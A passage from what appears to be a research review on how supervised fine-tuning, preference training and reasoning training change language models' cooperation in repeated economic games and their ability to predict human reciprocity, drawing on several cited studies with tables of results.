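Longer prompts might also lower cooperation simply because models handle them badly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that, in tests of five models on four tasks, performance fell as the input grew, even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and the text contained no distractions.

However, prompt length is unlikely to be the main cause of the memory curse. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma drops from 92% to 36% when the visible history grows from two rounds to five, which adds only three short lines to the prompt. Liu and colleagues also tested this directly in the trust game by keeping eighty rounds visible but replacing all except the most recent ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates (%) with those from unaltered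 histories.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 87.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 | 34.8 |

All five models cooperate more when 78 invented rounds precede the two real ones than when all eighty rounds are real. They also cooperate more than with the two real rounds alone, although the prompt is much longer. The content of the record evidently affects cooperation more than its length does.

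A model may treat the record of past rounds as evidence about its partner, which would be reciprocity, or it may repeat whichever action appears most often in the record. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls the second habit frequency bias. In its tests, models tended to repeat the most common action in their prompt even when the prompt showed that another action earned a higher reward, and reinforcement learning reduced the habit without eliminating it. The invented rounds show both players choosing the cooperative label 78 times, so reciprocity and copying would both raise cooperation.

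In one public goods experiment, copies of the same model played together but saw different numbers of past rounds. A GPT-OSS-20B player who saw two rounds contributed 38% of the time, while its two partners, who saw eighty, each contributed about 5%. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 71% and 49%. In both models, the players with longer histories gave less even though their partners were more generous on average, so they were not simply matching how others treated them. They may have been responding to old defections or copying their own earlier moves. But Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.3-70B players contributed about equally with either limit. In the trust game, all five models showed gaps of 10 to 28 points. History length alone may not explain those gaps, because the longer history always went to the second player, whose payoffs differ from the first player's.

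### The effect of history at each stage

All of those models had gone through post-training. To find at which training stage the sensitivity appears, Liu and colleagues ran each CoopShift checkpoint with two visible rounds and again with forty. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, averaged over the six two-action games.

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
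| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Mistral / Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

Every SFT and last-stage checkpoint cooperates less when given the longer record, while five of the seven base models cooperate as much or slightly more. About 70% of the added decline is present after SFT. The average difference between SFT and base models is −6.9 points, with a 95% interval of about −13.7 to −0.2, which only just excludes zero. The last stage brings a further change of −2.8 points, with an interval of about −6.9 to +1.2, so it is unclear whether preference or reward training adds to the decline.

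InternLM2 is the one exception to the general order. Its base model declines more than either later checkpoint does, but this may not be a response to how the others play, since the model plays nearly the same way whatever the game or payoffs.

The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1, which may have label habits, cooperate so often in most of the games that copies of them rarely defect against each other. Their near-zero changes therefore don't indicate how they would react to a defection. Without these three lineages, the average changes are −2.7 points for the base models, −7.3 after SFT and −9.0 at the last stage. The order of the stages stays the same, but with only four lineages the interval for the SFT effect runs from about −18 to +9.

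SFT models lose more cooperation than base models in public goods, common-pool, donation and Volunteer's dilemma games, but less in Assurance. SFT also made models respond more to payoffs, so their greater response to history may partly reflect greater sensitivity to everything in the prompt.

### How slower recovery lowers cooperation

A simple model shows how feedback in self-play can turn a small change in disposition into a large fall in cooperation. Suppose a group is either cooperating or not. In each round, a cooperating group breaks down with chance *b*, and a broken-down group recovers with chance *r*. Let *s* be the long-run share of rounds in which the group cooperates. Breakdowns and recoveries must balance in the long run, so

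*s* × *b* = (1 − *s*) × *r*, which gives *s* = *r* / (*r* + *b*).

If *b* is 5% and *r* is 20%, the group cooperates in 80% of rounds. Halving the recovery chance to 10% lowers the share to 67%, and reducing it to 1% lowers the share to 17%. Cooperating players are equally likely to stop in all three cases, but breakdowns last longer as the recovery chance falls, averaging 5 rounds in the first case, 10 in the second and 100 in the third.

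More frequent breakdowns can produce the same averages. With *b* at 10% and *r* at 20%, the share is again 67%, so the cooperation rate cannot distinguish a group that breaks down easily from one that recovers slowly. The order of the rounds helps because it shows how long each spell lasts. When *b* is 5% and *r* is 10%, spells of cooperation last 20 rounds on average and breakdowns last 10. When both chances double, the averages fall to 10 and 5 rounds.

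Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may change the balance between withdrawal and recovery, but they do not report the two rates. A change in either rate could produce their two-round and forty-round averages.

### Shown and hidden records

To remove the feedback, Liu and colleagues gave different checkpoints the same records and asked each for one decision. Their first test used the public goods game and covered only SFT and last-stage models. The records came from earlier games played by checkpoints of both kinds. Each model saw the prompt with or without the record. The prompt stated either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. The table gives contribution rates (%) and the effect, in percentage points, of showing the record.

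| Instruction and stage | Hidden | Shown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance, SFT | 58.2 | 41.9 | −16.3 |
| 99% chance, last stage | 63.4 | 41.4 | −22.0 |
| Final round, SFT | 51.5 | 35.8 | −15.7 |
| Final round, last stage | 46.6 | 34.6 | −12.0 |

The final-round rows matter because a response to the record there cannot be forward-looking strategy. No later round remains in which a reward or punishment could pay off. In these settings, keeping the unit also earns between 0.16 and 0.64 more than contributing it, whatever the others do. A player who wants only to maximise its own payoff should therefore keep the unit after any record. A player who wants to maximise the group's total should contribute after any record, since every contribution raises that total. If the record changes the decision, something else must be at work, such as a tendency to treat others as they have treated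 the player. (The argument would fail in Assurance, where past behaviour helps a player predict whether enough others will join.)

The measured effects in the final round are large but uncertain because lineages differ so much. The 95% intervals are about −36 to +5 points for SFT models and −42 to +18 for the last stage. When another round is likely, the intervals are about −28 to −5 and −34 to −10, which is good evidence that the models respond to records. However, removing the record also shortens the prompt. The researchers also average over generous and selfish records, so their results cannot show whether these models contribute more after generous ones, as a reciprocator should.

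Showing models the record of past rounds affects those from the last training stage more than SFT models when the game may continue, but less in the final round. If this reversal is real, some of the last stage's extra sensitivity to the record is strategic, because it depends on whether future rounds are possible. The reversal is 9.4 points, but Liu and colleagues' 97.5% interval (−24.3 to +2.5) includes zero.

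### Telling models that the game will continue

The second test included the base models and all seven games. Liu and colleagues wrote the records themselves, using seven patterns of play with 2, 10 or 40 rounds visible, plus a condition with no record. They compared the final-round instruction with the 99% instruction, which also told the model that others would see its action later and that it should maximise long-run points. The table gives the average change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the game may continue rather than ending.

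| Game | Base | SFT | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Common-pool resource | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Assurance | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Trust | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma (claim) | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

A player who cooperates to encourage future cooperation should cooperate more when more rounds are expected. The common-pool results fit this idea, and the average effect grows at each stage. In the Traveler's dilemma, however, the prospect of more rounds lowers claims, which is less cooperative, and this effect also grows at each stage. The other changes are small compared with the differences between lineages.

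The public goods results also depend on how the researchers asked the models to respond. In the shown-and-hidden test, the 99% instruction raised contributions by 6 to 17 points at both stages. With the scripted records, it lowered them by 3.9 points at the last stage. The researchers asked for a written rationale in the first test and only for an action in the second, but the records and payoffs also differed.

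### Single decisions and repeated play

The last stage often looks more cooperative than SFT in single decisions but not over 200 rounds. The public goods and Volunteer's dilemma results given earlier show this reversal, and Liu and colleagues also find it in the common-pool game, where the last stage is 3.5 points above SFT in single decisions but 7.1 below over 200 rounds. In the donation game, the last stage is less cooperative than SFT in both settings. The gap hardly changes in the assurance game, and in the trust game it moves the other way, from 3.9 points below SFT to 0.2 above.

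Feedback between rounds could make a model do better than its parent in a single decision but worse in a long game. This would happen if the model gives more readily but is slightly slower to resume cooperation after a breakdown. But the repeated prompts also mention future rounds, so the two settings differ in more than history.

The reversal is reliable only in the Volunteer's dilemma, where the shift against the last stage averages −9.9 points, with an interval of about −15 to −5. The average shifts are similar in public goods (−9.4) and the common-pool game (−10.6), but their intervals stretch from about −28 to well above zero. Less cooperation is least likely to mean retaliation in the Volunteer's dilemma, though, because a player who can see past rounds may reasonably take turns or leave the job to someone who has been doing it.

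### Retaliation, forgiveness or a longer prompt

Weaker forgiveness explains a larger decline in cooperation with forty visible rounds better than a stronger urge to retaliate does. A model limited to two visible rounds can already see the latest defection and respond to it. Extending the record adds only older rounds, so a model that cooperates less because of them is giving weight to defections that a tit-for-tat player would ignore. Copying explains the decline about as well as weaker forgiveness does, since a long record of defections also contains many copies of the uncooperative label.

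The trust game experiment with invented histories makes prompt length a less likely cause. But Liu and colleagues ran it only on post-trained models, most of them larger than the CoopShift checkpoints. Nobody has reported results from it for a base model and its SFT successor.

Much of the evidence needed to choose between these explanations may already exist, but Liu and colleagues publish only averages over all of CoopShift's scripted patterns. In one pattern, everyone cooperates for twenty rounds, and then only the model being tested cooperates. Comparing its next choice with its choice after unbroken cooperation would measure retaliation. In another, everyone defects for twenty rounds and then cooperates for twenty. With the last ten rounds visible, the model sees only cooperation, and with all forty it also sees the earlier defections. If it cooperates less when it sees all forty, and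 also less than after forty rounds of unbroken cooperation, then it is retaliating for the defections or copying them, and the difference is not due to prompt length. Two other patterns, in which only the model or only its partners cooperate, would show whether it repeats its own moves or responds to theirs.

Live games could provide the same information if the opponent changed its behaviour partway through. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used such switches in the prisoner's dilemma and found that language models adjusted within a few rounds. Testing successive checkpoints of one lineage this way would measure how quickly each stage retaliates when the opponent switches from cooperation to defection, and how quickly it forgives when the opponent switches back.

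## Prediction studies: which stage best anticipates human reciprocity

A base model that always chooses the same label may still have learned from its training text how people respond to being cheated. Its own play would not reveal this, so some researchers show a model the record of a game that people played and measure how well it predicts the next human choice.

### Reading predictions from word probabilities

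Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used this method to compare 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers. The pairs come from 23 families, with sizes from about 0.1 to 72 billion parameters. The data consist of 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of multi-round game:

- Bargaining (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value each round. The person accepts or rejects.
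- Persuasion (3,180): over 20 rounds, a seller describes products of varying quality and the person decides whether to buy. A buyer who has been misled can stop buying.
- Negotiation (1,182): a buyer and a seller alternate price proposals. The person can accept, reject or trade with someone else.
- Repeated matrix games (3,900): 195 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to pick the same option but each prefers a different one.

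The prisoner's dilemma, the only social dilemma of the kind discussed so far, accounts for 1,950 of these decisions. People can also reward and punish each other in the other games. In all four games, their opponents were language models or followed strategies taken from a language model. The matrix-game players knew they might be facing a machine, while the others saw only a name such as "Alice".

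The models predict the decisions of human players and do not play themselves. For each decision, the researchers write a prompt that contains the rules and the game so far and stops just before the decision word. They record the probability the model gives each possible next word. If a model gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.54 and "defect" 0.36, with the remainder on irrelevant words, its predicted chance of cooperation is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 60%.

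Shapira and colleagues then correlate these predictions with what people did, counting cooperation or acceptance as 1 and the alternatives as 0. The model with the higher correlation wins the comparison. They leave out a pair if either model puts less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if neither model's correlation reaches 0.3.

### Base models predict better once a game has a history

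| Human decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predict human choices better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons on multi-round games, including 81 of 94 on repeated matrix games. They still win 380 of 480 comparisons when the researchers keep every pair, so the result does not depend on the filters. Post-trained models do better on single decisions, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot matrix games and 62 of 90 on lotteries, which involve no other player.

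A similar reversal occurs within the multi-round games. The table gives base wins first.

| Game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

Of the three first-round results, only the one for bargaining is statistically clear, and the other two could easily be ties. In the prisoner's dilemma, post-trained models win 20 of 32 usable comparisons in rounds 1 to 3, which could also be chance. But base models win 93 of 116 in rounds 4 to 7 and 92 of 119 in rounds 8 to 10. The base models' advantage therefore appears as people gain experience with their opponents, which is when reciprocity can influence people's choices.

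Win counts don't show how much better the winner is. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation is 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more. In the repeated matrix games, the gaps are only 0.04 and 0.11. The comparisons also aren't independent. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs, all the models face the same human decisions, and some post-trained models appear in two pairs. The tiny p-values that Shapira and colleagues report therefore overstate the certainty, although base models win most of the pairs in each of the seven largest families.

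The one-shot matrix result is less secure than its 57–14 score suggests. In the researchers' pair-by-pair figures, both base and post-trained models' correlations with human choices in these games are all within about 0.16 of zero. No pair would therefore pass the 0.3 filter, and picking a winner between two correlations near zero means little. The lottery result rests on much higher correlations, often above 0.6.

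### Controls for prompt format

In the main comparison, base models received plain text, post-trained models received their usual chat format, and base models won by 9.7 to 1. Shapira and colleagues also gave both models the same format. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. The difference in format therefore accounts for part of the original ratio, but not for the base models' lead.

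The researchers also varied the wording in the bargaining and negotiation games. Some prompts told the model to act selfishly or to value fairness, and one asked it to predict what a participant had decided. Across the ten wordings that produced enough usable predictions, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Several other wordings produced too few because they omitted the structured ending of the prompt, which led the base models to put most of their probability on irrelevant words.

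These controls all take the answer from word probabilities, which may put post-trained models at a disadvantage. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the share of people who choose each answer to a survey or experimental question. Instruction-tuned models did far better when they wrote out percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, than when the researchers used the probabilities of the answer letters. Shapira and colleagues did not try written percentages, so their post-trained models may be able to predict human behaviour better than the scores indicate.

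### The reweighting explanation

Shapira and colleagues argue that preference training makes a model favour behaviour that people approve of over behaviour that people actually display. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of this training is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β),

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of response x, r(x) is the reward for that response and π*(x) is its probability after training. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. DPO aims at the same result.

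Suppose the starting model retaliates 40% of the time after a betrayal and forgives 60% of the time. Judges like forgiveness, so it earns one more unit of reward than retaliation, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of forgiveness by exp(1 / 0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39. The weights are now 0.4 for retaliation and 0.6 × 7.39 ≈ 4.43 for forgiveness, which gives a retaliation rate of

0.4 / (0.4 + 4.43) ≈ 8%.

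A weaker penalty permits a larger change. The rate falls to about 1% when β is 0.25, but only to 20% when β is 1. Under this formula, a moderate preference among judges could nearly eliminate a common human response from the model's output without erasing what the model learned about it.

However, this simple version would not produce the results that Shapira and colleagues found. In a second situation, after a worse betrayal, the starting model might retaliate 80% of the time, and the same reward for forgiveness might reduce that to 35%. The model now underestimates retaliation in both situations, but it still predicts more after the worse betrayal. Correlation measures only whether predictions rise and fall with people's choices, so errors in the overall level don't affect it. If these were the only two situations, the correlation would be the same before and after training.

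Some of the measured changes are much larger than a uniform reward for forgiveness could plausibly cause. In the repeated matrix games, the Llama 3.1 8B base model correlates with human choices at 0.41, and its post-trained version at −0.15. To produce this reversal, the reward would have to depend on the history of play and favour forgiveness most strongly where people are most likely to retaliate. Shapira and colleagues did not measure any model's rewards, so their data are consistent with reweighting but do not show that it happened.

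Their term "normative" also covers two different standards. They say that judges reward behaviour that is cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but their evidence of a normative shift is that post-trained models' predictions for one-shot games are closer to the equilibrium (a mean correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models). These standards conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is to defect and the socially approved choice is to cooperate. If approval explained the shift, models should cooperate more after preference training, but in Liu and colleagues' self-play games, post-trained checkpoints mostly cooperated less than base models.

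### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

Preference training usually starts from an SFT model. The π₀ in the formula is then that model, not the base model, so the formula does not cover the changes made by SFT. Shapira and colleagues compare base models with finished post-trained models, most of which have been through both stages. One pair isolates SFT, because DeepSeekMath's Instruct model precedes its reinforcement learning. In bargaining, the Instruct model's correlation with human choices is −0.06, against 0.19 for its base model. Both figures are too low to pass the filter, so this pair is only a hint that SFT alone can make a model worse at predicting human choices.

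Hu and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Their questions come from 20 datasets and cover opinions, moral dilemmas and risky choices, but not repeated games. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the distribution of human answers, and 0 means the model does no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often.

| OLMo 2 size | Base | SFT | DPO | Final model |
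|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Predictions get worse after SFT at all three model sizes. DPO makes them even worse at 7 billion parameters, but recovers most or all of the loss at the two larger sizes. Hu and colleagues read word probabilities from the base models but asked the SFT and DPO models for written percentages, so the base and SFT scores are not strictly comparable. This difference in method cannot explain the improvement from SFT to DPO at the two larger sizes. That improvement suggests that preference training does not always suppress realistic human behaviour.

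Research on the diversity of models' answers also casts doubt on preference training as the sole cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

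| Olmo 3 branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

On both branches, the largest loss of diversity has occurred by the end of SFT. The Think demonstrations came from only two other models, which may explain why that branch lost diversity so sharply. The developers trained the Instruct SFT model from the Think SFT model, using more varied data. This restored some of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed more.

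How much each stage narrows a model's output also varies with model size. In a story-writing test of OLMo 2, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step. At 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. At 13 billion, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. These results show that SFT can narrow a model's behaviour substantially before preference training begins, although the evidence comes from stories and summaries rather than games.

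### A broader test with human experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested predictions on a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. They measured the probability each model assigned to the response the person actually gave. The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a model that gives the actual response 50% scores 0.69 and one that gives it 10% scores 2.30. Lower scores are better. Unlike a correlation, this score also penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall.

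Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families were worse than their base models at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images. These gaps are small, but they have grown in successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models' predictions have improved.

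Psych-201 includes a public goods game and a set of repeated two-player games. The two-player data come from the same experiment as Shapira and colleagues' matrix-game data, so the two studies are not independent evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. Binz and colleagues found a gap in every domain, with the largest in reasoning and language tasks. They do not report a separate result for repeated games or distinguish SFT from preference training.

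The researchers checked whether post-trained models were just overconfident in their predictions. A model that shifts from 60% to 95% on the same response becomes too certain, but its best guess stays the same. Post-trained models' best guesses were also less accurate, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. Reweighting could still account for the lower accuracy. In the invented example above, the worse betrayal leads to retaliation 80% of the time before training and 35% afterwards, which changes the best guess from retaliation to forgiveness.

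Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's choices better than its base model even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of fine-tuning evidently depends on what the demonstrations contain. Demonstrations of a helpful assistant do little to preserve what a model has learned about people who hold grudges.

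### Predicting retaliation and retaliating

A model can predict human retaliation accurately and still cooperate after every defection when it plays. A model that plays strict tit-for-tat would also mispredict people who often forgive defections if its predictions matched its own play.

Predicting moves and playing the game are closer in base models, because an experimenter can turn a base model's prediction into a move by sampling from the same word probabilities. A base model that gives "defect" a 70% probability after a betrayal in a human transcript would defect 70% of the time when continuing that transcript. But the transcript includes the person's earlier moves, which are evidence of how that person behaves, while a self-play record contains only moves by copies of the model.

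Liu and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both tested six of the same base models, so we can compare the two abilities. The table shows four of these models, two with high contributions and two with low ones. It gives each model's contribution rate at the highest return in the public goods game and its correlation with human choices in the repeated matrix games.

| Base model | Own contributions (%) | Correlation with human choices |
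|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.8 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.5 | 0.41 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 20.3 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.8 | 0.46 |

Despite these opposite tendencies in their own play, all four predict people about equally well. SmolLM2 nearly always made the same choice, probably because of a habit of picking one label, but its predictions still varied with the human record. A base model's poor play is therefore weak evidence that pretraining taught it nothing about how people behave in games.

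These correlations do not prove that the models understand reciprocity. People tend to repeat their choices, and a model can predict those repeats without using the opponent's moves. If people choose each option equally often and repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a rule that always predicts a repeat has a correlation of 0.6 with their choices. The highest correlation of any base model in the repeated matrix games is about 0.5. The copying tendency described earlier could lead a model to predict repeats, and it would become more useful as the record grew, as the base models' advantage also grows.

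Sorting the predictions by the outcome of the previous round would separate these explanations. A model that has learned only that people tend to repeat their last move would predict continued cooperation after CD, when the person cooperated and the opponent defected. If the model has learned about retaliation, it would predict less cooperation after CD than after CC, when both cooperated, and the drop would be about as large as the one in people's actual cooperation. Shapira and colleagues have the data for this test but report only overall correlations.

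Pretraining supplies information about how people behave over many rounds, since most base models have no other source for it. It is less certain whether that information includes reciprocity or only the persistence of individual habits. The lower scores after post-training don't show that the model has lost this knowledge, because it may retain the knowledge even if the probability it assigns to a single word reflects it less. In its own games, the model may retaliate more, less or as often as before.

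## Paired-model experiments: reasoning-trained models and their counterparts

Some researchers have concluded that training a language model to reason makes it less cooperative. Most of their evidence comes from comparing a reasoning-trained model with a chat model from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, but the two models may differ in much more than reasoning training. Two CoopShift lineages allow a closer comparison because their developers released checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

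### DeepSeekMath before and after training on mathematics

DeepSeekMath is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek-AI. Its last training stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the group-scoring algorithm the company later used for R1-Zero. The table gives the cooperation rates (%) that Liu and colleagues measured before and after this stage in self-play with forty rounds visible, averaged over the four payoff values in each game.

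| Game | SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 35.7 | 3.8 |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Common-pool resource | 59.0 | 22.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 41.0 | 14.3 |
| Assurance | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Traveler's dilemma (claim) | 68.8 | 69.3 |

Training on mathematics problems, which involve no other players, nearly eliminated contributions to the public good. Chance cannot explain the drop, because at the highest return the five runs' averages had a standard deviation of only 6.6 points before the training and 0.7 after. A fixed tendency to pick the uncooperative label is also an unlikely explanation, because the later checkpoint still joins the Assurance project about three quarters of the time.

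The public goods results suggest that the training did not make the model better at working out its own interest. The prompt states a 99% chance of another round and asks for the most points in the long run, and groups that contribute less earn less.

The Volunteer's dilemma gives a sharper test, because even a player who cares only about the current round should sometimes volunteer. Let *B* be the benefit each player gets if someone volunteers, *c* the cost of volunteering and *q* the chance that any one player volunteers. A volunteer earns *B* − *c*. A player who holds back earns *B* unless both others also hold back, which is worth *B*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] on average. The two are equal when

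(1 − *q*)² = *c* / *B*, so *q* = 1 − √(*c* / *B*).

The table compares this single-round equilibrium with the two checkpoints' rates (%).

| Cost as a share of the benefit | Equilibrium | SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 65 | 45.9 | 16.5 |
| 37.5% | 39 | 43.8 | 14.9 |
| 62.5% | 21 | 38.4 | 13.7 |
| 87.5% | 6 | 35.8 | 12.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model rarely volunteers at any cost, although the equilibrium rate of volunteering changes tenfold across the costs. If the three players choose independently, nobody would volunteer in about 58% of rounds at the lowest cost. A player who held back could then expect about 30% of the benefit, while one who volunteered would keep 87.5%, so holding back this often is a poor choice even for a selfish player. The SFT checkpoint is closer to equilibrium at the two lower costs, and the RL checkpoint is closer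 at the two higher costs.

In the Traveler's dilemma, a player who reasons step by step about undercutting the other's claim should claim less, but the average claim hardly changes, so this game also gives no sign that the training made the model better at calculating. The training may instead have taught the model to treat games as textbook exercises in which the uncooperative answer is correct, or it may have specialised the model so narrowly that it plays unfamiliar games badly. The model's written rationales might help decide between these explanations, but CoopShift does not analyse them.

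### Nemotron-Cascade through seven stages

NVIDIA published a checkpoint after each stage of Nemotron-Cascade's post-training. Liu and colleagues tested all of them, using slightly different payoffs from those in their main experiment. The table gives average cooperation (%) over the six two-action games. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, when the history limit rises from two rounds to forty.

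| Checkpoint | Training added at this stage | Single decision | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 | −6.4 |
| SFT | Demonstrations of dialogue, reasoning and code | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 | −10.6 |
| RLHF | A learned reward for human preferences | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 | −19.9 |
| Instruction following | Rewards for obeying explicit constraints on the response | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 | −11.7 |
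| Mathematics | Rewards for correct answers | 63.4 | 69.1 | 57.5 | −11.6 |
| Code | Rewards for passing tests | 59.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 | −7.5 |
| Software engineering | Rewards for repairs that resemble reference repairs | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 | −10.4 |

Mathematics training does not reduce Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation as it did DeepSeekMath's. With forty rounds visible, Nemotron-Cascade's average cooperation rises by 1.6 points, less than the usual variation between runs. The two lineages can be compared directly if the trust game is left out. On the remaining five games, mathematics training lowers DeepSeekMath's average from about 45% to 24%, while Nemotron-Cascade's goes from 53% to 54%.

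In the later stages, code training lowers cooperation by 6 points when two rounds are visible, well beyond the variation between runs. The mathematics, code and software stages together lower cooperation in single decisions by 5.7 points. With forty rounds visible, they lower it by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. In this lineage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes the model slightly less likely to cooperate in a single decision and has no clear effect on cooperation in a long game.

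Training the model to follow instructions produces the largest change. It raises cooperation by 15 points in single decisions and by 17 points with forty rounds visible, and it removes much of the extra sensitivity to history that appeared after RLHF. Payoffs also affect cooperation less. In the five games without trust, moving from the most to the least favourable payoff lowers cooperation by 12.6 points after RLHF, but by only 0.8 points after the instruction-following stage.

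A weak response to payoffs could reflect carelessness or an attempt to follow the instruction to maximise long-run points. Cooperation is sustainable at every payoff tested in the public goods and donation games, so a player who takes that instruction literally has little reason to cooperate less when cooperating gives up more points immediately. This is a guess, however. A player who pursued the goal successfully would nearly always contribute in those two games, but the checkpoint's average over the five games is only 53%.

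Nemotron-Cascade also doesn't isolate the effect of first learning to reason at length, because its SFT demonstrations already included reasoning alongside general dialogue and code. Cooperation with forty rounds visible fell by about 9 points during SFT, and any of these kinds of data could have contributed. By the end of training, average cooperation had returned to about the base model's level (54.3% against 54.5%), but the final model's cooperation still fell more than the base model's when more history was visible.

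### Chat and reasoning models from the same company

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared commercial and open models in six games that each required one decision, testing each model 100 times per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points and either keep them or give them to the partner, who receives double. Each player therefore ends with 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect, while a lone defector ends with 300. Their public goods game has four players, and each 100-point contribution returns 50 points to every player. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

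| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated (of 100) | Public goods, contributed (of 100) | Dictator, average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 50.0 → 9.9 |

The reasoning version gives less in all twelve comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gives less with extended thinking, but it still cooperates in more than 90 of 100 trials in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The Claude and Qwen comparisons turn written reasoning on and off in one model, so they measure the effect of using written reasoning rather than of training a model to do it.

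Comparing DeepSeek V3 with R1 reveals almost nothing about how reasoning training affects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 trials, so R1 could not cooperate much less. This floor effect would hide even a strong effect of training. The public goods and dictator games left more room for a fall, and R1 cooperated less than V3 in both.

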